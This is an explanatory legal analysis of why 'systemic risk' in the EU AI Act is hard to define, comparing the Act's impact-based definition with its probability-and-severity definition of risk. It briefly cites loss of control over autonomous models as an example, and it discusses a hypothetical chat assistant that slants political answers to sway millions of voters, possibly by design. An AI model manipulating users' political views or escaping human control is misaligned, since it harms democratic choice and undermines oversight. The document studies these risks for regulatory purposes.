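# Why "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act is hard to define: impact on the market and society versus probability of harm

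## What does the EU AI Act mean by systemic risk, and what depends on it?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has become applicable in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products and services that people use, such as a program that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that many of those products run on. Every company that offers such a model in the EU has some duties, and a company whose model carries "systemic risk" has considerably more. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by its impact on the market and on society, and sets no level of probability or severity at which a danger becomes systemic.

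### Models, providers and kinds of legal text

The current text of Article 3(63), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. A familiar example is the language model behind a chatbot. The chatbot is the system, and the same model may also be used in a translation tool or a customer-service line. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

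The provider is the company, public body or person that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not customers pay, and wherever the provider is based. A firm that adjusts another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office supervises the providers of these models. The "Union market" is the EU's internal market, where goods and services circulate under common rules.

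A provider that wants to know its duties has to consult several kinds of text, which differ in legal force. The articles are the law, and because the Act is an EU regulation, they bind directly in every member state. The recitals, which are the numbered reasons that precede the articles, create no duties by themselves, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the legislation. Commission guidelines explain how the Commission reads the law. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines on the definition of an AI system as not legally binding, and the same is true of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models.

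A code of practice is a set of voluntary commitments. A provider may rely on one to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities presume it has met the duties the standard covers. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that following a code does not give a provider this presumption. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

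The AI Act defines systemic risk in a binding article, but most of the examples that make the definition concrete are in a recital and in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, neither of which is binding.

### The two definitions

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk in general by combining how probable a harm is with how severe it would be, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out. Engineers and insurers would recognise this definition. Comparing the risk of a common accident that bruises a few people with that of a rare one that kills thousands requires estimating how often each happens and how bad it is.

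For a risk to be systemic under Article 3(65), it must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" found in general-purpose AI models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever a laboratory releases a stronger one. The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, meaning how widely businesses and individuals use them, or from negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". These effects may fall on fundamental rights, public security, public health, safety or society as a whole. The last element is the possibility of spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's provider through the firms that build on it to the people who use the result. For example, a flaw in one widely used model can appear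 in thousands of products.

| | Risk, Article 3(2) | Systemic risk, Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | Any | High-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models |
| Likelihood | "Probability" | "Reasonably foreseeable", for negative effects only |
| Size | "Severity" | "Significant impact" |
| Who or what suffers | Open | The Union market; public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society |
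| Spread | No requirement | At scale across the value chain |
| Minimum level | None | None |

The Act's definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk" fit together badly. The Act defines risk in terms of probability and severity, and it calls systemic risk "a risk", so systemic risk should involve both. But the words that distinguish it from other risks concern impact, reach and effects. The closest reference to likelihood is "reasonably foreseeable", which qualifies the negative effects, not the reach. Neither definition gives a figure, such as a number of deaths, a sum of money or a yearly probability, that a provider could compare with its own estimate.

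Suppose one model has a hundred million users and occasionally gives them mildly bad advice, while a specialised model has a few thousand users and a small, unknown chance of helping one of them make a pathogen. Article 3(65) gives no way to weigh the first model's reach against the second's worse possible outcome. The formula in Article 3(2) would rank the two models, but only if someone could estimate the probability and severity of harm from the pathogen.

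Other parts of the Act are more concrete. Before police use live facial recognition in a public place, Article 5(2) requires them to consider the "seriousness, probability and scale" of the harm that would follow if they did not use it, and of the consequences for people's rights if they did. One of the two branches of the definition of "widespread infringement" in Article 3(61) requires harm, or likely harm, to people's collective interests in at least three member states. A "serious incident", under Article 3(49), must lead to an outcome on a fixed list, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The drafters evidently had this kind of language available but used none of it in Article 3(65).

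In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission defines systemic risks more plainly than the article does, as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its examples, taken from recital 110, are easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. This definition leaves out the Union market, which is central to the binding text. Like the article, it does not specify how probable a large-scale harm must be.

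### A late addition

Some of the awkwardness probably comes from how the category entered the law. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the risks of general-purpose models became a central concern only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when work on the Act was well advanced. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 (europeansources.info). *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes negotiations that turned to "foundation models" and "frontier models", nearly derailed the Act, and settled on the general-purpose model as a catch-all term, with systemic risk as the test for extra duties. The older part of the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, largely by their use, as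 the European Commission's *AI Act* overview shows. For general-purpose models, the law has only two categories, with systemic risk or without it. Carey objects that this all-or-nothing test gives up the proportionality that a risk-based law is supposed to have.

### What depends on the definition

All providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model has systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. Its provider must:

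- evaluate the model by standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, together with their sources, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, along with possible corrective measures;
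- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The term "systemic risk" determines both which models fall under Article 55 and what their providers have to look for, because the evaluation and the risk assessment are both directed at systemic risks. To classify models, the Act relies on a presumption based on the amount of computation used in training, which avoids the need to measure the risk itself. The assessment has no equivalent, so a provider whose model is covered still has to work out which dangers count as systemic and how far to reduce them. Reporting depends less on the term because "serious incident" has its own definition, and providers can secure a model against theft or intrusion without a theory of systemic risk.

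A provider also loses some exemptions when its model is classified as having systemic risk. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are normally exempt from part of the documentation duty, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative inside it. Neither exemption applies to a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the law can treat a model as placed on the market when a company builds it into its own system, unless the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving third parties and do not affect people's rights. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

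The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special transitional rules for models already on the market by then. The Commission could not enforce them for another year. Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission's investigative powers over these providers date from the same day.

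The Commission now has fairly strong enforcement powers. Articles 91 to 93 cover requests for documents and information, evaluations of models, and requests for measures, according to the titles listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Explorer*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict its access to the market, and that refusing a request for information is enough to bring a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with yearly sales of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. Most other breaches of the Act have the same maximum, while the maximum for prohibited practices is much higher, at 7% or €35 million, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

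These powers and fines apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, so the systemic-risk label does not raise the maximum fine. It adds grounds on which the Commission can fine a provider, including failure to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The law does not state how large a risk must be to count as systemic.

### The 2026 amendments

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. It did not change the definitions of risk (Article 3(2)) and systemic risk (Article 3(65)), the rules and procedure for classifying models (Articles 51 and 52), or the extra duties (Article 55). The omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it gave providers of general-purpose models no such delay.

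One change affects these models indirectly. Until July 2026 the Commission could formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, making its voluntary commitments on systemic risk more like general rules. The new Article 56(6) removes that option. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish its assessment.

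The European Union's lawmakers did revise one definition in Article 3, that of a "safety component", on which the classification of some high-risk systems depends. According to Recital 7 of the omnibus, the old wording was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems qualified, and it risked covering too many of them. Critics have made a similar complaint about "systemic risk", but none of the omnibus's 47 recitals discusses that term. The unchanged text is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers were content with it, since they may not have reopened the question in a law that was mainly about high-risk systems.

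## What counts as a significant impact on the Union market or on society?

The 2026 amendments did not change the impact clause in Article 3(65). The clause is long and has no numbered parts, and it is open to dispute whether a risk must affect the Union market to count as systemic.

### The grammar of the clause

The clause describes a risk "having a significant impact on the Union market", either "due to their reach" (the models' reach) or "due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on one of the listed interests, from public health to society at large. It ends with "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

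On the most natural reading of the definition, a systemic risk must always have a significant impact on the market. The phrase "due to" appears twice in parallel, so reach and negative effects are two possible causes of that impact. A model that badly damaged public debate but did not affect the market would then carry no systemic risk.

The grammar counts against another possible reading, in which "or" introduces a separate condition and negative effects on society are enough by themselves. Without the words about the market, the sentence would describe a risk "due to" negative effects, when the risk is what might cause those effects. If the drafters had wanted two independent conditions, they could have dropped the second "due to" and written of a risk having an impact on the market or negative effects on society.

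The recitals, however, fit the idea that harm to society is enough. Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include negative effects on democratic processes, the dissemination of discriminatory content, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. None of these depends on the market, and "economic security" is just one item among many. Recital 111, on classification, mentions the internal market only in connection with reach. Under that recital, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach. The European Commission's phrase "risks of large-scale harm" also fits this idea. But recitals and official explanations cannot override the words of an article, so they support the looser reading without settling the question.

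The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) ("the Code"), the systemic-risk chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, follows the grammar of the Act's definition. Its Appendix 1.2.1 lists three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and "said impact" can spread at scale across the value chain. Yet the five types of risk from which signatories begin their search, set out in Appendix 1.1, are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, not to the market. Signatories therefore have to ask whether each social harm they consider would affect the market. The glossary adds that the Act's own definitions prevail over any competing interpretation of the Code, so the Code's reading is not binding.

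The word "having" is also awkward, because a risk is a possibility, and the harm would affect the market only if it occurred. Most readers will take "having" to mean "that would have". The text supports this reading for negative effects, since it includes effects that are merely foreseeable. The words about reach contain nothing similar, so a strict reader could insist that a widely used model must already be affecting the market. They also don't include the word "negative", so an impact due to reach could, taken literally, be entirely beneficial.

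The words "that can be propagated" could describe the negative effects, the impact or the risk itself. If they describe the negative effects, they don't apply when a model's impact is due to its reach. If they describe the impact or the risk, they always apply. The Code's drafters read them as describing the impact. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, quote the definition with an extra "and" before these words. This makes the phrase a further condition on the risk, and they accordingly treat proneness to spread as a separate element of the definition. Their reading is sensible, but the official text has no "and" and is more ambiguous than their quotation suggests.

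The market is easy to overlook. In the same paper, Hacker and colleagues divide the definition into three elements: significance along some dimension such as public health or fundamental rights, specificity to high-impact capabilities, and proneness to spread. They leave out the market here, but later write that one must still show a separate market impact, and they criticise the Act for requiring this.

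How well a case fits the definition can depend on what the words on propagation modify. Suppose a model helps someone make a pathogen. The disease would spread from person to person, not along the value chain. The model's dangerous ability can spread along the chain, however, because every product built on the model may offer it. The pathogen case therefore fits the definition best if the risk is what must be able to spread. A hidden flaw in a model that thousands of firms have built into their products fits on any of the three readings. The requirement is fairly easy to meet on each reading, since the text requires only that spread be possible.

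"Impact" also occurs twice in the definition, with different meanings. "High-impact capabilities" describes how a model compares with the most advanced ones, while "significant impact" describes what happens to the market. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI* presents a 2025 paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow in the group, who regards the two phrases as unclear and redundant. He finds two interpretations of systemic risk in the definition, and attributes the difficulty to where the risk originates and how far its effects extend in the internal market. The emphasis might matter because a provider that stresses "high-impact" will look mainly at what its model can do that weaker models cannot, while one that stresses "significant impact" will look mainly at how much of the market the harm would touch, and could dismiss a dangerous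 capability because few people have access to it.

Karathanasis then tests the Code's list of systemic risks against five factors: market impact, societal impact, dual impacts, propagation, and dependence on context. "Dual impacts" covers risks that affect both the market and society. That category is useful only if some risks affect one without the other, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that always requires an impact on the market. Karathanasis's main worry is that providers will exploit the ambiguity. A company could concede that a danger is significant but deny that it is "systemic", or point out that it fits none of the listed categories. The wording allows such arguments, though the concern is about incentives and does not depend on any company having tried them.

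### Narrow and broad readings of "Union market"

If a risk must affect the market to be systemic, which risks qualify depends on what "market" means. Hacker and colleagues distinguish a narrow reading, covering economic or commercial interests, from a broad one that also covers fundamental rights.

The argument for the narrow reading starts from the EU's limited powers. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to, and Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows it to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. A law based on Article 114 needs a connection to the market, and the drafters may have written that connection into the definition. The Act also grew out of EU product-safety law, which governs goods that companies sell. Its preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *EU UK AI navigator*, begins by stating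 that the Act's purpose is to improve how the internal market functions. The narrow reading also fits ordinary usage, since most people who hear "market" think of buying and selling.

The argument from legal basis is weaker than it looks. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also rests on Article 114, and Hacker and colleagues point out that a risk can be systemic under that law without affecting the market. A law can help the market by replacing many sets of national rules with one, even if some of its provisions protect other things. Similarly, the 2026 regulation amending the AI Act names only Article 114 in its preamble, yet it added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and its recitals justify the ban by the victims' dignity, privacy and integrity. The AI Act's own preamble cites Article 16 TFEU, on personal data, alongside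 Article 114, but this gives the broad reading little support, because Hacker and colleagues, citing recital 3, trace the rules on general-purpose models to Article 114.

The narrow reading also produces odd results. Large-scale discrimination violates people's dignity and their right to equal treatment, but its effect on the market may be indirect or diffuse. False information that distorts democratic debate or damages someone's reputation may barely show up in economic figures. Hacker and colleagues add environmental damage from AI's energy use to these examples. A provider following the narrow reading would still count the economic effects of these harms, such as the wages people lose and the good staff employers miss because of discrimination in hiring, but would leave out the injustice itself.

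Hacker and colleagues base the broad reading on the idea that law creates markets, citing scholarship that goes back to the economic historian Karl Polanyi. Treaties and legislation designed the EU's heavily regulated internal market, and fundamental rights are part of that design. If rights help to constitute the market, serious damage to rights is damage to the market. The Act gives this argument some support. Article 1(1) lists the protection of fundamental rights among the Act's aims, and Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers much that has nothing to do with commerce. Under Article 3(65), a market impact can come from negative effects on fundamental rights.

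The last point can also support a narrower, economic reading. The article treats effects on fundamental rights as a cause of the market impact, and a cause is normally different from its result. If harm to rights is itself an impact on the market, the words "significant impact on the Union market" add almost nothing to the list that follows, and courts are reluctant to read words in a statute as having no effect. Hacker and colleagues concede that the wording is not conclusive but prefer the broad reading. They call a purely economic test outdated for a technology that changes social relations and politics.

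A more modest interpretation would treat "Union market" as a geographical limit, so that the harm has to fall within the EU. This would explain the phrase without making every harm an economic one. But the drafters had simpler words for this purpose, such as "at Union level", which describes systemic risks in Article 55.

The broad reading better fits the Act's purposes and recitals, though the narrow one is closer to the wording of the sentence. The choice hardly matters for the worst dangers, because an engineered epidemic or a long failure of the electricity grid would close shops and factories and so meet even the strictest economic test. The two readings give different results for slow, widely scattered harms, such as bias, loss of trust and distortion of public debate.

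### Reach

Reach is the only part of the clause for which the Act gives a number. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model individually. Under one of them, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The next criterion is the number of registered end-users, but the Annex sets no threshold for it.

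The presumption is based on access, so a model that 10,000 small firms have signed up for but rarely open would meet it. A chatbot with 50 million private users and 9,000 business customers would not, although the Commission could still take the private users into account. The presumption also does not help a provider identify which harm to look for. *Recital 110* states that systemic risks increase with model capabilities and reach, but it does not explain how greater reach increases risk.

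*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill this gap. It is one of six studies that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and does not represent the Commission's position. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. Counting such indirect exposure would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model, which would make the measure useless for regulation.

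The choice is practical, but it fits the Act imperfectly. The definition of systemic risk concerns what can spread across the value chain, and a slanted article that a newspaper produces with a model may influence thousands of readers who never use the model. Röttger and colleagues also set aside another sense of reach, the use of a model in critical places such as hospitals, banks or infrastructure, where a model with few users could still matter a great deal.

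For people who use a model through a website or an app, the proposed measure is the number of registered users who send it more than a set number of requests in a given period, such as a month. If the service doesn't require registration, the measure counts internet addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person may use several. Many firms reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to it. To the company that offers the API, such a firm looks like a single user, even if a million people use the firm's product. Röttger and colleagues therefore want the firm to report its own user numbers and the regulator to add them up for each model. Some people would be counted twice, but the researchers expect the overall effect to be negligible.

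They reject easier alternatives such as download counts, social media mentions and search volumes, because these measure popularity, cannot isolate users in the EU, and in some cases are easy to manipulate. They also reject surveys, because people know that they use ChatGPT, for example, but usually do not know which version of which model is answering them. The Act's rules apply to models, so product-wide figures are of little help.

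The proposal has two thresholds. A reporting threshold would determine which companies have to submit monthly figures. Röttger and colleagues expect it to lie in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. A separate "trigger" threshold would determine when a model's reach becomes relevant to systemic risk, and they suggest a level in the millions. Both figures are rough because there is little public information on how many people use each model, especially within the EU, so they suggest collecting data for several months before fixing the levels. They leave open whether the Act permits such a reporting duty. They also use "provider" for any company that makes a model available to users, which is broader than the Act's use of the term.

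Röttger and colleagues justify counting users by explaining how wide use does harm. Chat assistants influence what information people see and how it is framed. Each conversation may shift a user's views only slightly, but across millions of users the shifts can add up to an effect on society. The harms they describe are mostly biases: a political slant, gender or racial stereotypes, a preference for US cultural norms, or misleading answers on subjects such as climate change. A model doesn't need to be especially advanced to cause any of these harms.

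They contrast this with harm from frontier capabilities, which only the strongest models have. Such a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and one malicious user might be enough. Harm from wide use comes from ordinary people using the product as intended. This harm is probably less severe, since wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but Röttger and colleagues think it is almost certainly occurring already. The remedies also differ. Protecting a model's parameters from theft helps prevent misuse of its capabilities but does nothing about a political slant, which a provider would have to find by examining large numbers of answers to ordinary questions.

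The theory is plausible and explains why a regulator might care about user numbers. But it goes directly from small effects on individuals to an effect on society, and leaves out the market. In Article 3(65), reach matters because it gives a model an impact on the Union market. The harms that Röttger and colleagues describe would therefore qualify most easily if "market" has its broad meaning, or if harm to society is enough. The harms also have to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which is hard to show for a bias that weaker models share.

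The final Code emphasises reach less than the Act does. Appendix 1.2.2 lists "reach-dependent" as one of six contributing characteristics, alongside others such as speed and irreversibility, and Appendix 1.3.3 lists the numbers of business users and end-users among possible sources of risk. Röttger and colleagues, working from the third draft, found that it put little emphasis on harms from wide use, but that most of its commitments were general enough to cover them. They also acknowledge drawbacks to giving reach more weight: more companies would have to comply, attention might shift away from the most dangerous capabilities, regulators would need expertise in social effects as well as security, and rules on bias could prove politically contentious.

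### How much "society as a whole" can hold

"Society as a whole" is the broadest item on the Act's list. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) show in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* how much academics have put under such a heading. They searched three academic databases for work on AI and large-scale harm and found 1,452 documents, not counting duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, then checked 112 documents in full and kept 86.

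The team used these documents to draw up 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. "Harms to non-humans" includes the development of AI that can suffer, and "irreversible change" includes lasting damage to cultural norms and human relationships. A second list contains 50 sources of these risks, including biased training data, energy-intensive computing, competition between states and people's tendency to trust machines too much.

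The method used by Uuk and colleagues partly explains the breadth of their taxonomy. They adopt the Act's definition but take it to mean large-scale risks to society. Their search terms included "existential risk", "structural harm" and "societal impact", and none required an effect on a market. They recorded the risks described in the literature without judging whether any were plausible, and they present the taxonomy as a first version based on a rapid review that included many documents that had not been peer-reviewed. The categories also overlap, since discrimination is itself a violation of fundamental rights. The taxonomy is good evidence of how far scholars have extended the idea of large-scale harm from AI, but much weaker evidence of what Article 3(65) covers.

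Still, official guidance retains much of this breadth. The examples that signatories of the Code have to draw on when they look for risks include public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. A provider that follows this list has to consider whether its model might contribute to depression, carbon emissions or the decline of parliaments, and then decide which of these effects is significant.

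That would require a way to compare these harms, which have no common unit. A provider can measure damage to health in deaths or lost years of healthy life, and economic damage in euros. It can also count the people whose rights are affected, but the count does not show whether a thousand unfair loan rejections are worse than ten wrongful arrests. For democracy, it is not clear what to count. Turnout, trust in institutions and the share of voters with false beliefs are all measurable, but a society can do well on one and badly on another, and none can be converted into a measure of health or economic damage. The Act's general definition of risk refers to "severity", but to place a discriminatory model and one that endangers health on a single scale of severity, a provider would have to decide how much equality is worth in terms of health.

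Some harms are also hard to measure. Uuk and colleagues observe that systemic risks are usually cumulative and rarely have a single source, which makes them more like climate change than an accident. One of the 50 sources of risk they list is the difficulty of perceiving, measuring and recognising harm. Counting victims can also miss part of the damage. If people stop trusting photographs, courts and newspapers suffer because they depend on that trust, even though no particular person is injured.

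Critics of the narrow, economic reading of "Union market" tend to overlook that it supplies a unit, money, in which a provider could try to compare a cyberattack with a wave of misinformation. The comparison would be crude and would undervalue harms to things people do not buy or sell. The broad reading includes those harms, but the provider, and later the AI Office, must then weigh different kinds of harm by judgement, without a common unit.

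### A slanted chat assistant with 50 million users

Suppose a chat assistant has 50 million users in the EU and leans to one side in politics. When people ask about taxes or migration, it puts one camp's arguments first and states them more persuasively. Röttger and colleagues use a similar example, a model that tends to argue against AI regulation. Assume also that the underlying model is among the most advanced and that its skill at persuasion makes the slant dangerous, so that only the impact clause is in doubt.

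If the slant changed the vote of one user in a thousand, that would be 50,000 votes. That many could decide who governs after a close national election, but might not change any result if they were spread over 27 countries.

On the narrow reading, the provider has to look for economic consequences. News publishers might lose readers to the assistant, and some business customers might leave because of complaints, but these effects are probably small. A change of government could have very large economic effects, but it would be hard to trace them to the assistant. It would be even harder to call them damage, since one purpose of an election is to let voters choose a different economic policy. The provider could conclude in good faith that the slant has no significant impact on the market.

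A product with 50 million users has a significant impact, as the AI Office might point out, and the clause names reach as a cause of market impact. But the assistant would have the same 50 million users if it were perfectly balanced. If user numbers were decisive, every popular assistant would be treated alike, whether or not it is slanted, and the provider would not learn which features to correct.

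On the broad reading, the provider considers the users as citizens. Free political debate and the right to vote are part of the legal order that constitutes the market, so distorting them is an impact on the market. Recital 110 mentions negative effects on democratic processes, and the number of users makes the effect hard to dismiss as trivial. If harm to society is enough by itself, the result is the same, and the provider doesn't need to define the market.

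| Reading of the clause | What the provider looks for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Market impact necessary, in the economic sense | Losses to firms, workers or consumers in the EU | Not systemic, because the economic damage is small or untraceable |
| Market impact necessary, with rights as part of the market | Damage to fundamental rights and political debate | Systemic, if the distortion is significant |
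| Negative effects on society enough | Damage to society, including democratic processes | Systemic, if the distortion is significant |

The last two rows depend heavily on the condition "if the distortion is significant". The Act gives no measure of slant and does not specify whether 50,000 or 5,000 votes would be significant.

The words on propagation could also matter. If people can use the model only through the provider's own app, the value chain is very short, and the provider might argue that the slant cannot spread through it. That argument fails if the same model also runs a newspaper's search tool and a homework app for schools, because the slant then reaches people who have never opened the provider's app. The argument is also irrelevant if the words on propagation apply only to the negative effects and the AI Office relies on the model's reach.

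A provider that has signed the Code may have to treat the slant differently depending on how it arose. Every signatory must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. If someone built the slant in to influence voters, it fits that description, and the provider has to assess the risk whatever "market" means. If the slant is an accident of the training data, "strategic" hardly describes it, and the provider has to return to the general definition and choose how to read it.

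## Where does the probability of harm come in?

The provider of the slanted chat assistant could work through the whole impact clause without estimating how likely the slant was to change an election. But the Act's general definition of risk includes probability, so whether the provider needs an estimate depends on how that definition fits into Article 3(65). Nobody has a reliable way to make such an estimate for the gravest dangers.

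### Article 3(2) inside Article 3(65)

The definitions in Article 3 apply throughout the Act, so it should be possible to replace "risk" in Article 3(65) with its definition from Article 3(2). A systemic risk is then a combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and this combination is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale across the value chain.

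Much of the Act's definition of systemic risk makes no sense if "risk" means a combination of the probability and severity of harm. That combination is a measurement, and a measurement can't disrupt a market. A higher probability of harm may lead insurers to raise their premiums before any harm occurs, but the drafters surely meant more than that. A probability also can't spread along a value chain, although each new product built on a model creates another opportunity for harm.

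The word "actual" causes a different problem, because an effect that has already happened is no longer a matter of probability. One could assign it a probability of 1, so that the risk depends only on its severity. One could also treat it as evidence of future harm, since a model that has helped one fraudster will probably help another. Both approaches are workable, but the text doesn't specify which to use or how to weigh harm that has happened against harm that may never happen.

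The substitution does help with the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues consider three ways of reading the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. If "risk" means a category, such as help with cyberattacks, almost nothing qualifies, because older models pose risks in the same categories. If the capabilities only have to be present in the most advanced models, even ordinary text production might count. The third reading relies on Article 3(2) and treats a risk as specific if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. They think this reading prevails, although they would have liked a more open one. Suppose a weaker model gives an attacker a 1-in-10,000 chance of success and a new one gives the same attacker a 1-in-1,000 chance. The tenfold increase is specific to the new model, even though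 the category of risk is the same.

This reading fits the statement in recital 110 that systemic risks grow with capabilities. It also means that a provider cannot avoid probability entirely, because it has to compare two models' risks. Even a large danger would not count as systemic if it were the same in old and new models.

Article 3(2) defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, which is vaguer than the "product" Hacker and colleagues write of. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that each part of the definition is open to interpretation, and that different ways of combining the parts can give different results. They found no official method for calculating risk in anything from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. Their paper is about AI systems, but the definition is the same for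 models. They argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would presumably give a catastrophic harm priority over a trivial one even when the trivial one is much more likely.

The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, was more explicit. It defined a "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability of occurrence, duration and ability to affect people. The final Article 3 has no such definition, and in Article 3(65) "significant" describes the impact, not the risk. Parliament's wording would not have set a minimum level either, but it would have made it hard to argue that probability was irrelevant.

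### What "reasonably foreseeable" requires

The Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable". In ordinary legal usage, harm is reasonably foreseeable if a careful person in the same position, with the knowledge available at the time, would have anticipated it. Foreseeability therefore depends on what people know, which may have little to do with how often the harm occurs. An airline can foresee that one of its planes might crash, although the chance on any given flight is tiny. A hidden flaw that is certain to corrupt a model's answers on a particular date might still be unforeseeable because nobody knows about it.

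Likelihood has some relevance. "Reasonably" probably excludes far-fetched scenarios, and a court could treat a scenario as far-fetched because it is extremely improbable. But the phrase sets no minimum probability, and the minimum might sensibly vary with the harm. For example, a 1-in-10,000 chance deserves some thought if the harm is a thousand deaths, but not if it is a spelling mistake on an invoice.

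Like the definition of "widespread infringement", Article 5(1)(b) refers to likelihood directly. It bans an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities if the system "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm, and Gasiola and colleagues point out that applying this ban requires assessing the concrete probability of harm. By contrast, the European Commission's page shows that Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that "may result from" foreseeable human behaviour, and "may" expresses only a possibility. A court would normally assume that different words in the same law have different meanings. The better view is therefore that a foreseeable effect need not be likely.

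That result suits the purpose of the rules. Nobody thinks an engineered epidemic is likely in any given year, so requiring harm to be likely would exclude most of the catastrophes the category exists to cover. But it is easy to show that a danger is foreseeable once someone has described it in print, and researchers have described a great many. A foreseeability test can exclude dangers that no one could have thought of, but it does little to rank the rest.

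### Two harms with the same expected cost

A simple example with invented figures shows what is at stake. One model costs each of its 50 million users about €2 a year through small errors in bookings and bills. The loss is practically certain. Another model causes no everyday losses, but each year it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs €100 billion. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size:

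- small errors: 1 × €2 × 50,000,000 = €100 million a year;
- disaster: 1/1,000 × €100,000,000,000 = €100 million a year.

The two are equal on this measure. Other tests separate them, and not always in the same direction.

| Test | Small errors | Possible disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm large if it occurs? | Doubtful: €100 million in total, but €2 each | Yes: €100 billion |
| Is the harm likely? | Yes | No |
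| Is the harm reasonably foreseeable? | Yes | Yes, if a careful provider would have thought of it |
| What is the expected harm? | €100 million a year | €100 million a year |

A test based on impact would count the rare disaster as a systemic risk but not the frequent small errors, unless reaching 50 million users is enough to make their impact significant. A test based on likelihood would count only the errors. Article 3(65) reads mostly like an impact test, with foreseeability added to exclude the most far-fetched scenarios.

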